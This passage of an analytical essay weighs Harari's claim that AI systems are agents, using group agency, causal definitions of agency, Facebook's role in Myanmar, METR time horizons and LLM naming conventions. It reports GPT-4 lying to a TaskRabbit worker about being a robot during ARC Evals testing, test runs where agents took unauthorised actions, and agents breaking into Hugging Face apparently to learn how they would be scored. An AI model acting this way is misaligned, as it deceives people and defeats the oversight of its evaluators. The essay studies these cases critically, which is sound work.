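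Most people in organisations are easier to replace than Petrov was that night. Runciman reads Hobbes's state as a mechanism designed to work whatever the abilities of the people in it, and an ordinary bureaucracy comes close to that. Suppose an office must carry out an unjust order, and each clerk has a one in ten chance of refusing. If one refuses, the supervisor hands the file to the next. The chance that three clerks in a row refuse is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so with three clerks the order goes through 99.9 per cent of the time, even though each of them is free to refuse.

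That calculation assumes that the clerks decide independently. If a shared scruple means that either all of them refuse or none does, the order fails one time in ten, a hundred times as often as when they decide independently. Harari's reply is therefore stronger when many people refuse together than when one person refuses alone. A government that wants to do something monstrous needs thousands of officials and soldiers to go along with it, and sometimes they don't. If software did their work, the government would no longer need their consent. The bureaucracy case weakens the idea that each person in the chain is a safeguard, but Harari still has a good reason to care about removing all of them.

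Automated trading is a harder case for Harari's argument, because people were already no longer making each trade. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the US stock market, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. US regulators later reported that the program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. If the volume rose from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, for example, the first program would try to sell 18,000 in the next minute instead of 9,000.

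At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost a thousand points on the day. Then the exchange's own software stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. A person had started the selling program, and traders could have switched their programs off, but no person approved the individual orders. This closely resembles the chain of computers in *Nexus* that brings down a market, and it happened fourteen years before the book came out.

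Harari could say that the selling program was too predictable to be AI, since it followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence. But then something other than AI had already taken the person out of the chain. Or he could say that the program was AI, as List's broad use of the term would allow, since List counts financial trading systems and even sophisticated vending machines as examples. In that case, the AI that came first was fairly unremarkable software, in use for years before language models could hold a conversation.

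### A god, a church and a central bank

If a bank can be an agent, can money and gods be agents on the same grounds? Money fails List's conditions. A euro has no record of how things are and no goals, and economists can explain everything it does by what people expect of one another. But the European Central Bank is as good a candidate as any company, because its Governing Council studies forecasts, has a target for inflation and votes on interest rates. When newspapers write that the euro "wants" lower inflation, they are describing a goal of the bank or its council.

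Believers need no theory of groups to say that God knows, wills and acts. Whether a god is an agent is a harder question for someone like Harari, who thinks that gods are human inventions. For an invented god to be an agent that acts through its worshippers, as a bank acts through its staff, it would need a procedure for turning their many opinions into a single view, and shared worship does not supply one. Catholics and most Protestants pray to the same God but differ over whether he permits remarriage after divorce, so Christians' beliefs alone give two answers about what God wants and no way to choose between them.

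A church has a way to make decisions. List counts churches as group agents, and Runciman calls the Catholic Church a corporate entity that has lasted two thousand years. In 1966 most members of a papal commission favoured relaxing the Church's ban on contraception. Two years later Pope Paul VI upheld the ban, and this became the Church's position, although most of the commission had disagreed and many Catholics have ignored the ban since. A historian can describe this decision without judging whether the Pope understood God's will correctly.

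Some religious practices fall in between. In the Acts of the Apostles, the eleven remaining apostles must replace Judas. They put forward two men, pray, and draw lots, and the lot falls on Matthias. They take the outcome as God's choice. If we leave God out of the explanation, no person chose Matthias, much as no person chose the supplier in the flour order. But the lot could not respond to anything about the two men, and it would have been just as likely to fall on Matthias if he had been a thief. A loan committee, by contrast, usually gives a different answer when the applicant's income is different.

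So Harari can accept group agents and still keep most of his first step. Currencies and gods, as he understands them, act only through people and have no judgments of their own. He was wrong to put corporations in the same class without qualification. A company exists because people accept it, as a currency does, but it also has a procedure for forming its own judgments.

### Latour's actors, and what is left of "first"

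The French sociologist Bruno Latour would have thought all these tests too strict. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), he defines an actor as anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs. A speed bump is an actor because drivers who ignore a sign will slow down for the bump to protect their suspension. Latour also addressed the American debate over whether guns or people kill people, arguing that a man holding a gun is a different actor from the man or the gun alone because the gun lets him do new things. He would say the same of a person holding Harari's knife.

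In this sense the baker's banknote is an actor, and so is a statue of Rama, and AI is a recent addition to a very large class. That does not refute Harari, who never denied that knives and banknotes make a difference. He means something narrower by "agent", and so do List and Pettit. Harari and Latour could agree on every fact about the flour order, including which program sent which message, and still disagree about whether the ordering system belongs in a class with speed bumps, because that depends on the definition used.

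Latour's definition is useful for studying how objects shape what people do, but it is a poor guide to what worries Harari. It groups a speed bump with a trading program, although only the program adjusts its behavior to new information. It also leaves out whether anyone involved could have refused, which is a question of fact whatever terms we use.

Under the narrower definitions, calling AI the first artificial agent is mostly wrong. If an agent needs its own record of the world, its own goals and some means of acting on them, then courts, churches and companies were agents centuries before AI, provided that List and Pettit are right about even a few of them. If an agent must also work without a person at every step, automated trading programs qualified before language models. Harari can call AI the first only if he means the first non-human member that both comes up with ideas, as companies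 do, and runs without people, as trading programs do.

That combination is still a large change, as the loan committee shows. A program from the 1990s could apply the bank's rule once an officer had typed in the answers to *p* and *q*, but the bank still needed someone to read the baker's accounts and judge them. A language model can read the accounts and produce those answers too, so the three officers have nothing to vote on unless the bank decides to keep asking them.

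## Whether AI systems decide or carry out human decisions

If a bank uses a language model instead of its three loan officers to review a baker's accounts, the baker may get a refusal letter that no employee has seen. Harari would say that an AI decided. His critics would say that the bank's managers decided when they wrote the lending rule and switched the software on. Both can be right, because "decide" has several meanings, and a machine is far more likely than a person to decide in one sense but not in another.

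### Four meanings of "decides"

A thing can decide in any of these senses:

- It settles what happens. A tossed coin settles which team kicks off.
- It selects means to a goal that someone gave it, and selects differently when the circumstances differ. The ordering system did this if it picked the first supplier because of the baker's deadline.
- It adopts goals of its own. The ordering system would do this if it began sending spare flour to a food bank that nobody had mentioned.
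- It acts for reasons and can answer for them. A loan officer can explain her refusal to the baker, defend it, or admit that she got it wrong.

Settling a question is not enough for Harari's argument, because a coin toss can do that too. But anyone can check that the ordering system's choice, unlike a coin toss, depends on the baker's deadline. If he had written "before Sunday" instead of "before Saturday", the second supplier's cheaper offer would have met the deadline, and a system that worked properly would have taken it.

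Harari's numbered argument needs AI systems to choose the means to a goal and their output to take effect before anyone has looked at it. He more or less accepts this in *Nexus*, where he grants that people set the goals in his main examples but says the algorithms had a lot of freedom in how to reach them. He claims more in his speeches. The knife in his Davos speech decides by itself what to cut, which means it chooses what to do. The systems in his examples are closer to a knife that someone has told to make dinner and that works out which vegetables to chop.

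Except for the food bank, everything the baker's system pursues is a derived goal. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe how one goal leads to several derived ones. When someone asks a system to manage a meeting, it breaks the job into scheduling the participants, setting an agenda, writing a summary and following up. The person didn't ask for an agenda, but the system produces one because it helps with the meeting. They conclude that AI systems already behave like agents "without intrinsic intentionality", with goals that still come mostly from people.

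It can be hard to tell a derived goal from a system's own goal. One rough check is to withdraw the original request. If the baker cancels his order and the system stops looking for flour, the search was only a means to fulfil his request. If it carries on, something other than his request is causing the search, though that could easily be a bug.

Engineers mostly don't care where a goal came from. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, found no agreed definition of "agent" in the history of AI research and proposed three minimum requirements. The system must have lasting effects on its environment, pursue objectives through several planned steps, and keep track of the state of things between interactions. A basic chatbot doesn't meet these requirements, but the baker's ordering system would if it kept a record of past orders, even though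 every objective came from him. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call a system of this kind an "agentic tool", meaning that it acts with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. That term fits the baker's system better than Harari's "agents, not tools".

### A mouse on ice

Engineers' definitions rely on words like "pursue" and "objective", which are about as hard to define as "decide". In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid such words. They define agents as systems that would change their policy, meaning their rule for acting, if their actions affected the world differently. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent,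 because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse steps left or right, but there is ice, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and on the left otherwise. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

The first product covers the runs where it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, and the second covers the runs where it slips and the cheese is on the left. Stepping left gives it only 0.30, so it should step right.

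The experimenter then changes how the world works and lets the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials. If the cheese is now on the right only one time in ten, the mouse's chances of reaching it by stepping left or right swap, so it should step left. If the cheese stays put but the ice now makes the mouse slip three times in four, it should also step left, in order to slide right. A mouse that makes these switches is adapting its behaviour to the results.

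A further check rules out coincidences. Suppose a machine carries the mouse to a random square whichever way it steps. Moving the cheese should then not change the mouse's steps. If the steps still follow the cheese, they do so for some reason other than getting it.

The test separates Harari's shared stories from machines quite well. Take a commandment. Deuteronomy tells lenders to cancel debts every seventh year. According to the Mishnah, the early collection of rabbinic law, lenders responded by refusing loans as the seventh year came near, and the sage Hillel introduced a document that let them collect through a court. The commandment was hurting the poor people it should have helped, and its text stayed exactly as it was. Hillel was the one who adapted. (The test applies to the text and leaves God aside.)

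A currency fails too. Suppose raising interest rates began to push inflation up instead of down. The European Central Bank's council would stop raising them once it noticed, but a euro note would stay the same piece of paper. Bitcoin is a slightly better candidate, because its software adjusts the difficulty of producing new blocks of transactions about every two weeks to keep production steady. But if raising the difficulty somehow sped up production, the software would keep raising it.

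In that respect bitcoin is like a thermostat, an example Kenton and colleagues discuss. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent by their definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts, but the policy it produces is frozen once training stops and usually does not adapt.

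The baker's AI agent is harder to classify. Its model is also frozen, because nobody retrains it between orders, but it takes in text. Suppose a fault in the ordering tool swaps two suppliers' names, so that each receives the other's orders. If the baker mentions this in his request and the system then names the second supplier in order to reach the first, it has adapted as the mouse did on very bad ice. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is so easy to tell them in words that the consequences of an action have changed, and someone can tell a language model the same way. Whether it then adapts has to be tested, and a given system may adapt to some changes and not others.

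### Where the test is contested

Whether the baker's warning changed the system's policy depends on where one draws the line between the rule and the information fed into it. A sceptic can say the policy never changed, because the system has one fixed rule for turning text into more text and the warning was part of the text. But the sceptic could say the same about a person if her brain works by fixed laws and the warning is one more input.

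Kenton and colleagues admit that their method may label a variable as a decision in one model of a system but not in another, depending on which other variables the researcher has included. In the discussion thread *discovering agents* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the parts of a real physical system are not already sorted into policies and mechanisms, and asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy. Another, Roman Leventov, objected that a mechanism exists only in the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it directly.

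One of the paper's authors answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so the reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He hoped to say more one day about "proper agents", which adapt without anyone redesigning them. He also conceded that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in a place. He thought the test was valuable because it provides an experiment that one could run in principle.

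Harari means something close to "proper agent." But the thermostat example also gives his critics an argument, because a device often looks like an agent only when we count the people behind it.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Harari's main example of algorithms that make decisions is Facebook's recommendation system. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, after hateful posts about them had circulated on Facebook for years. Harari writes in *Nexus* that people composed the posts but algorithms picked which ones to spread, and he compares the algorithms to newspaper editors rather than printing presses. Facebook's managers had given the algorithms the goal of increasing engagement, roughly how much users click, share and watch. The algorithms learned by trial and error that outrage increases engagement.

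A recommender of this sort does rather well on the causal test if we include its retraining. If Burmese users had clicked more on cookery videos, training on those clicks would have made it recommend more cookery videos. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar case. One of them, Tom Everitt, had earlier proposed with others to stop recommenders from pushing people towards extreme views by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may not help if engineers build the model from past clicks, because a change in how people react to recommended content would then change the model, and through it what the system recommends. They say one can then read the system as influencing people in a goal-directed way.

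Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, responded to Harari's Davos speech by arguing that talk of AI agency hides the people and companies responsible. Facebook's role in Myanmar illustrates her point. The sentence "The algorithms decided to spread hatred" leaves out the managers who chose engagement as the goal and chose to expand in a country where they had hardly anyone who could read the posts. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problematic content in early 2015. People outside the company had warned it repeatedly. Myanmar's military ran its own pages to spread propaganda. Facebook employees removed the army chief's account in August 2018, which suggests that they could have done it earlier.

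Grammar helps to hide the people behind an AI system. Freire and colleagues note that in a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents the program as a speaker. The sentence "a euro bought bread" similarly presents a coin as a buyer, but readers know that a coin has no intentions. They may be less sure about an algorithm, and a company facing a lawsuit has a good reason to leave them unsure.

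The best reply to Bender is that describing what a system selected does not excuse the people who deployed it. If a man lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground, we can say that the dog chose which child to bite and still blame the man. The complaint against Facebook depends partly on the software having selected things. Its managers could truthfully say that none of them chose to recommend a particular post about the Rohingya. The charge is that they built software that would make millions of such choices and then barely monitored it.

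Harari makes this reply harder to give by writing in *Nexus* that, even if the algorithms deserve only one per cent of the blame, the violence was the first ethnic cleansing that was partly the fault of a non-human intelligence. Fault implies acting for reasons and answering for them, and nothing in the example suggests that a recommendation algorithm does either. He could have said that the software contributed to the violence while blaming only Facebook, the people who wrote the posts and the army.

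How much the recommender contributed is also uncertain. Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a hostile review of *Nexus*, argues that Harari "stacks the deck in favor of AI and against human agency", and that he treats the spread of a conspiracy theory among people already inclined to believe it as a sign that nearly everyone is easy to persuade. Many people in Myanmar were already hostile to the Rohingya. A 1982 law had left most Rohingya without citizenship, and mobs attacked them in 2012, when few people in the country were online. The recommender determined what many users saw, but not what the soldiers did.

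### A library that places orders

Even if a recommender selects things, a language model may be a different sort of machine. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 paper in Science, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that people should stop thinking of large models mainly as intelligent agents. They see the models as a new way for people to use what others have learned, as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies were before them.

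A price is a good example of what they mean. When frost ruins a wheat harvest, flour gets more expensive, and a baker buys less of it without knowing about the frost. The price condenses what thousands of farmers and traders know into one number and leaves out most of the detail. A language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of human writing. When the baker asks one how long to let his dough rise, he is drawing on the knowledge of generations of bakers, so it would be strange to credit the model with the recipe or worry about what it wants.

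This explains a great deal about chatbots and makes Harari's alien seem less mysterious, but it explains the ordering system less well. A library only stores what people know about buying flour, whereas a model in an AI agent uses that knowledge to place orders, based on three offers that nobody had written down when the model was trained. Developers also no longer rely on human text alone. They train models on tasks by trial and error and reward the runs that succeed, and Kenton and colleagues classify this kind of process as an agent.

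The comparison with bureaucracies doesn't count against AI agency as clearly as it seems to, because some bureaucracies are agents if List and Pettit are right about the loan committee. A thing can be both a social technology and an agent, and there may be no single answer to which of these AI really is that holds for chatbots, recommenders and ordering systems alike.

### Sampling and choosing

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, has a more radical objection that would apply to the ordering system as much as to a chatbot. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) starts from moral responsibility. A man who deceives a customer on purpose can be blamed, unlike a man who hurts somebody during an epileptic seizure, because the deception expresses a commitment that he can defend or repudiate. To have commitments, Keshet argues, an agent must be able to regard its actions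 as its own, and its thoughts must mean something *to it*. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so a wrong reading is a malfunction and not a mistake made by the thermometer.

Keshet thinks language models are in the same position as the thermometer, and that the way they produce text confirms this. Suppose a model writing the flour order reaches the supplier's name and gives the first supplier a probability of 0.70, the second 0.25 and the third 0.05. The software draws a name at random in those proportions, so in a hundred runs about twenty-five orders would go to the second supplier. Nothing in the draw endorses one supplier over another, although it might look as if the system had changed its mind. Keshet says that randomness makes an output hard to predict but does not give it an author.

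He thinks the same objection applies to newer "reasoning" models, even though they write out intermediate steps before they answer. A program can generate several candidate answers and keep the most frequent one, but it does this by counting the answers, without weighing them as reasons. He adds that a model may produce an argument that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in the next, with no need to reconcile the two, whereas an officer at the bank would be expected to explain the inconsistency.

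Keshet is right about the draw, but the draw isn't essential. A developer can set the software to take the most probable name every time, and then all hundred orders go to the first supplier. We still need to explain why the first supplier was at 0.70 to begin with, and why, in a system that works, that figure would fall sharply if the baker had written "before Sunday". We look for that sensitivity to the deadline when we ask whether something selects means to a goal. The software has it whether or not it then draws a name at random, and calling the process statistical doesn't change that.

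He might answer that the sensitivity is a pattern copied from human writing, with no grasp of what a deadline is. Bender has made a well-known similar argument. In Freire and colleagues' retelling, she and Alexander Koller imagined a very clever octopus that listens in on messages between two stranded people until it can impersonate one of them. It does well until a reply requires it to connect words with things it has never been able to observe. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text has learned the form of language without its meaning.

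Some evidence counts against the strongest version of this claim. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and others, who trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's moves changed. So a program can learn something about a world from records of moves alone. Freire and colleagues warn against reading too much into such results, and they doubt that a representation which tracks the world amounts to understanding it. An ordering system also gets some feedback that the octopus didn't, because the suppliers' answers and the order confirmation come back to it as text, though it never sees any flour.

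### Dennett's chess player and a Valentine's party

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, then seeing whether the predictions come out right. He called this the intentional stance, and it doesn't require knowing what goes on inside the thing. For example, the quickest way to predict a chess program's next move is to suppose that it wants to protect its queen and believes your bishop is threatening her, since working through its code would take weeks.

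Philosophers disagree about what taking the intentional stance toward a program implies. Freire and colleagues consider the stance a useful strategy that implies nothing about what the program is really like, and Keshet says much the same. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) read Dennett as going further, quoting his claim that any system we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On that reading, there is no further fact, beyond the successful predictions, about whether the system really believes anything.

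Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI agents built on language models have beliefs and desires under most theories of belief and desire. Their example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is a program that stores its observations as sentences, uses a language model to select the ones that matter, and plans its day from them. The researchers wrote into one resident's description that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, she invited everyone in the town, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their suggestions into the plan.

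According to one popular theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. The party planner fits this theory, since it would be hard to say what her many conversations had in common without mentioning the party. One worry is that the theory also attributes beliefs to thermometers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply on Dennett's behalf that a thing has beliefs only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as an artefact does. All we need to know about a thermometer is that it shows the temperature, but no description that short covers the party planner.

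Some theories still exclude her. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that part of believing something is being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so a system without consciousness would be at best a borderline believer. The party was also a derived goal, because a person had typed it in.

Harari's argument does not depend on settling this dispute. Keshet is arguing about moral responsibility, and so far he has the stronger case. Nobody has shown that a language model can answer for what it did as a loan officer can, and he is right to leave responsibility with designers, users and institutions. But Harari needs only the claim that AI systems select means, and Keshet's argument does not refute it. The system still selected which supplier got the flour order, even if Keshet calls this "statistical selection".

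### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Harari's other favourite example is a lie that OpenAI's model GPT-4 told during testing. In early 2023, before the model's release, a group called ARC Evals tested whether it could do dangerous things on its own. In Harari's account, GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. When he asked whether it was a robot, it told him that it had a vision impairment, and he helped. Harari stresses that nobody had programmed it to lie.

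*The TaskRabbit example*, ARC Evals' own record of the test, gives a less dramatic account. The testers told the model in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire someone to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name, and a debit card with 250 dollars on it. The model had no web browser, so a researcher carried out the commands it produced and described each page to it in text. The worker opened the account quickly and asked nothing about robots.

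When GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA. Its output proposed handing the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would not have helped. A researcher replaced this line with one pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the model then asked him for help. He solved one puzzle, and when a second appeared, he asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and then it gave him one. It also gave him five stars and a tip, but the puzzle had expired by the time it entered his last answer, and the researcher ended the run without the model having got into the account.

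Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in an early analysis of the case that the model had massive human support. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a blog post that draws on her analysis, repeats this point. The record supports it, since people supplied the plan to hire someone, the website, the money, the typing and one crucial step of reasoning. ARC Evals says it allowed such help at the time because it wanted to explore abilities slightly beyond what models could manage, and that in later tests it stopped helping models that got stuck.

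The model's own contribution was small but real. It wrote the advertisement, offered 20 dollars, picked a worker from the list, and came up with the vision impairment without anyone suggesting an excuse. But the prompt had listed a false name among the details that "may prove helpful", so the testers had pointed the model towards concealment before the worker asked anything.

We can't tell from one run whether the model lied to get the puzzle solved or produced the excuse because stories about robots in disguise tend to go that way. Applying the causal test would mean running the same conversation many times and, in half the runs, adding to the prompt that this worker is especially keen to help robots. If the excuse disappears from those runs, it was a means to the goal, and if it stays, the model was following a familiar script. The record of the TaskRabbit run contains no such comparison,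 so Harari's example supports only the weaker claim that a system produced a deception nobody had asked for while working, with a lot of help, towards a goal people had given it.

### What AI systems did alone in 2026

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that better models won't change this. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades as people reorganised their work around them. They also distinguish what a system is able to do from the power people give it. For example, even a highly capable model can't make a payment without access to a bank's payment system. Where mistakes have serious consequences, they expect firms to limit access, monitor what systems do and keep the means to stop them, because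 software that acts unpredictably is bad for business. They expect much future work to consist of this supervision.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Harari's forecast that AI bureaucrats will run banks and armies within a few years looks much too quick. Reason's reviewer makes a cruder version of the same complaint, that nobody in Harari's stories deploys a countermeasure. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how much people will let AI systems decide, and it doesn't show that the systems decide nothing. A new employee or a dog is given limited access because either might do something people haven't chosen, whereas nobody needs to monitor a hammer. A defender of Harari can also doubt that firms will be careful enough, because a bank whose rival approves loans in ten seconds will be under some pressure to stop checking each one.

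Figures from 2026 bear on both halves of the disagreement. The research group METR, formerly ARC Evals, gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

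A system working through a task of that length makes hundreds of small selections that no person makes, so systems can now select means over much longer stretches than GPT-4 could. The 16-hour figure is the time a person would need for the task, and the model may run for far less time. The model also fails half the time on tasks of that length. If a project consisted of three such tasks, and success on one had no bearing on the others, the model would finish all three in one attempt out of eight. METR says that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Since METR sets every task, the horizon also doesn't measure whether a model would ever adopt a goal of its own.

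Tests for unauthorised behaviour get closer to that. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 122 test runs in which it looked for actions that nobody had authorised. It found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs, or about 8 per cent of them.

Those 19 actions are hard to describe as carrying out human decisions, because people had set the task and the limits, and the systems went past the limits. But this doesn't show that the systems had goals of their own. A contractor who knocks through a wall without asking, because it is the quickest way to fit a new kitchen, is still doing the job he was hired for. METR reached a similar view of the agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, which seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. Cases like these support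 Harari's fear of a system that pushes people aside without malice while pursuing something they asked for, but give less support to his "will to survive". The rate of 8 per cent in a test also doesn't carry over directly to offices and bakeries, where the tasks, permissions and supervision are different.

Anthropic has published the nearest thing to a measurement of who decides inside a working organisation. In September 2026 it reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervise that work, and Claude was not fully autonomous on any part of the research that Anthropic measured. The company used its own models to make the ratings and has an interest in seeming both advanced and careful, so there is some reason to doubt the exact percentage. If the figure is roughly right, Claude chooses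 most of the steps in about a quarter of the work, while a person at Anthropic still sets the goal and can stop the work.

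## Whether AI systems make shared stories of their own

Members of a network, as Harari uses the term, also come up with ideas, and he worries most about ideas that hold strangers together. At Davos he asked his audience to imagine AIs founding a religion with millions of followers. According to the Digital Watch transcript, he said this should not sound far-fetched because almost all earlier religions claimed that a non-human intelligence created them.

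An AI system would have to get through three steps to make a shared story:

1. It produces a new story.
2. Other AI systems or people take the story up, by repeating it or relying on it.
3. The story coordinates behaviour, because those who accept it act on the expectation that others accept it too.

Suppose the baker's ordering system shows him a message that flour milled on a Thursday rises best. Any chatbot can produce such a claim, and producing it completes only the first step. The second step begins when other bakers repeat the claim. The story reaches the third step if mills then charge more for Thursday flour, and even bakers who think the idea is nonsense pay the extra because their customers insist on it. Thursday flour then has a value that depends on what people expect of one another, as a currency does.

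It also matters who spreads the story. If a journalist finds the baker's message funny and prints it, the story has passed through a person who could have ignored it, as every story did before AI.

### Move 37 and the flood

Blockworks' *On alien intelligence and the end of human history*, a review of *Nexus*, quotes Harari as saying that AI may be a more momentous invention than the printing press or even writing, because it generates ideas by itself.

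His best evidence comes from AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in Seoul in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where hardly any professional would have, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and the match. Harari takes this to show that people had left whole regions of Go unexplored in more than two thousand years of play.

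Programs can do more than rearrange what people have given them. AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. It calculated that a human player would choose move 37 about one time in ten thousand, so imitation does not explain the move. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

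But a game of Go has a winner, so AlphaGo could try strange moves in millions of games and learn from the results which ones were good. A program that invents a god has no such result to learn from, so it can't find out whether the god is a good one unless people or other programs adopt it.

People did adopt AlphaGo's ideas. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the professionals' play became both better and more original after programs overtook them. AlphaGo therefore meets the first two steps. The third is doubtful, because a strong opening move wins games even against an opponent who has never heard of it. In that respect it is more like a discovery than a currency, which works only because people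 accept it.

Language models face a different objection, that they only recombine human writing. The Thursday flour story is made of old parts (flour, weekdays and superstition), but so are human myths. In both the Babylonian and Genesis flood stories, a man receives a divine warning, builds a boat, takes animals aboard, comes to rest on a mountain and sends out birds. In one Babylonian version the gods send the flood because people make too much noise, while in Genesis God sends it because people are wicked. Few readers would say that the Genesis story contains nothing new.

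A story can be an AI system's own even if it reuses old material. A stronger objection is that a person may have combined that material. Someone who types "invent a religion about lobsters" has supplied much of the idea, and it is hard to tell from the finished text how much.

### The watchers

At Davos, Harari gave the name "the watchers" for human beings as an example of AI creativity, but he cited no source. The example most likely came from safety tests. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of a podcast interview with the technology critic Tristan Harris, reports Harris's claim that OpenAI's model o3 coined "the Watchers" for researchers while they were evaluating it. Harris gave that interview after Davos, so Harari cannot have got the name from it, but both men may have heard about the same tests.

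Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, has described the word "watchers" less dramatically. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, it appears in a list of odd words from a model's written reasoning, along with "gloom", "vantage" and "marinade". The model used such words more often as training went on, but their meanings changed with the context and never became fixed.

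If that is right, "watchers" was an ordinary English word that a model used strangely, and hardly a name AIs had agreed on for humanity. A name needs users who expect each other to understand it. Researchers, podcasters and Harari himself turned "watchers" into one as they passed it from a model's reasoning to a stage at Davos.

### How a population of models settles on a name

AI systems can agree on a name when an experiment gives them a reason to. *Evolution of language*, a study of eBay data, defines a convention as behaviour that everyone follows and expects others to follow. Names are arbitrary, but once people have settled on one, each of them does best by using it.

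In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Science Advances, 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether populations of 24 to 200 language model agents would settle on a shared name. In each round, the software paired two agents at random and asked each to choose a name from a short list. They gained points if they chose the same name and lost points if they did not. Each agent had a record of its own recent rounds but was not told that it belonged to a population.

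With ten names and random choices, a pair matches only one time in ten at first. An agent that has just scored with "Q" has that success in its record, so it is more likely to choose "Q" again, which gives its next partner a reason to choose "Q" as well. Eventually nearly the whole population uses one name, although no agent has seen more than its own few games.

The models' individual preferences did not fully explain which name won. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* summarises the result: a population can settle on a word that its agents would be unlikely to choose alone. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. A company could therefore test one model, find no preference for any name, and still see a thousand copies of it develop a preference together.

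They also added agents that always gave a rival name, whatever their partners said. A large enough minority of these agents could overturn a convention, and the size needed depended on the model and on which name they were trying to replace.

A simple rule gives an idea of why size matters so much. Suppose 200 agents all say A, and an ordinary agent says whichever name it heard from most of its last five partners. Twenty of them now switch to B for good. The chance that any one partner says B is then about 0.1, and the chance that at least three of the last five did is

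10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009.

Only about one ordinary agent in a hundred says B at any time, and A survives. If 40 agents switch to B, the chance of hearing B from a partner is 0.2, and the same calculation gives a 0.058 chance that an ordinary agent says B. Ordinary agents who start saying B raise the chance that others hear it, so the share of ordinary agents saying B goes from 6 per cent to 10, then 14, and keeps rising until almost everyone says it. Under this rule, the minority needs to be about one in six agents for B to replace A.

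The threshold depends on the model's rules. In one of the simplest models, a single committed agent can be enough, according to *The emergence of consensus*, a review of such models. The threshold seems to be higher for people. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola and colleagues (2018) had groups of people play a similar naming game, and the groups changed their convention once about a quarter of the players were committed to a new one.

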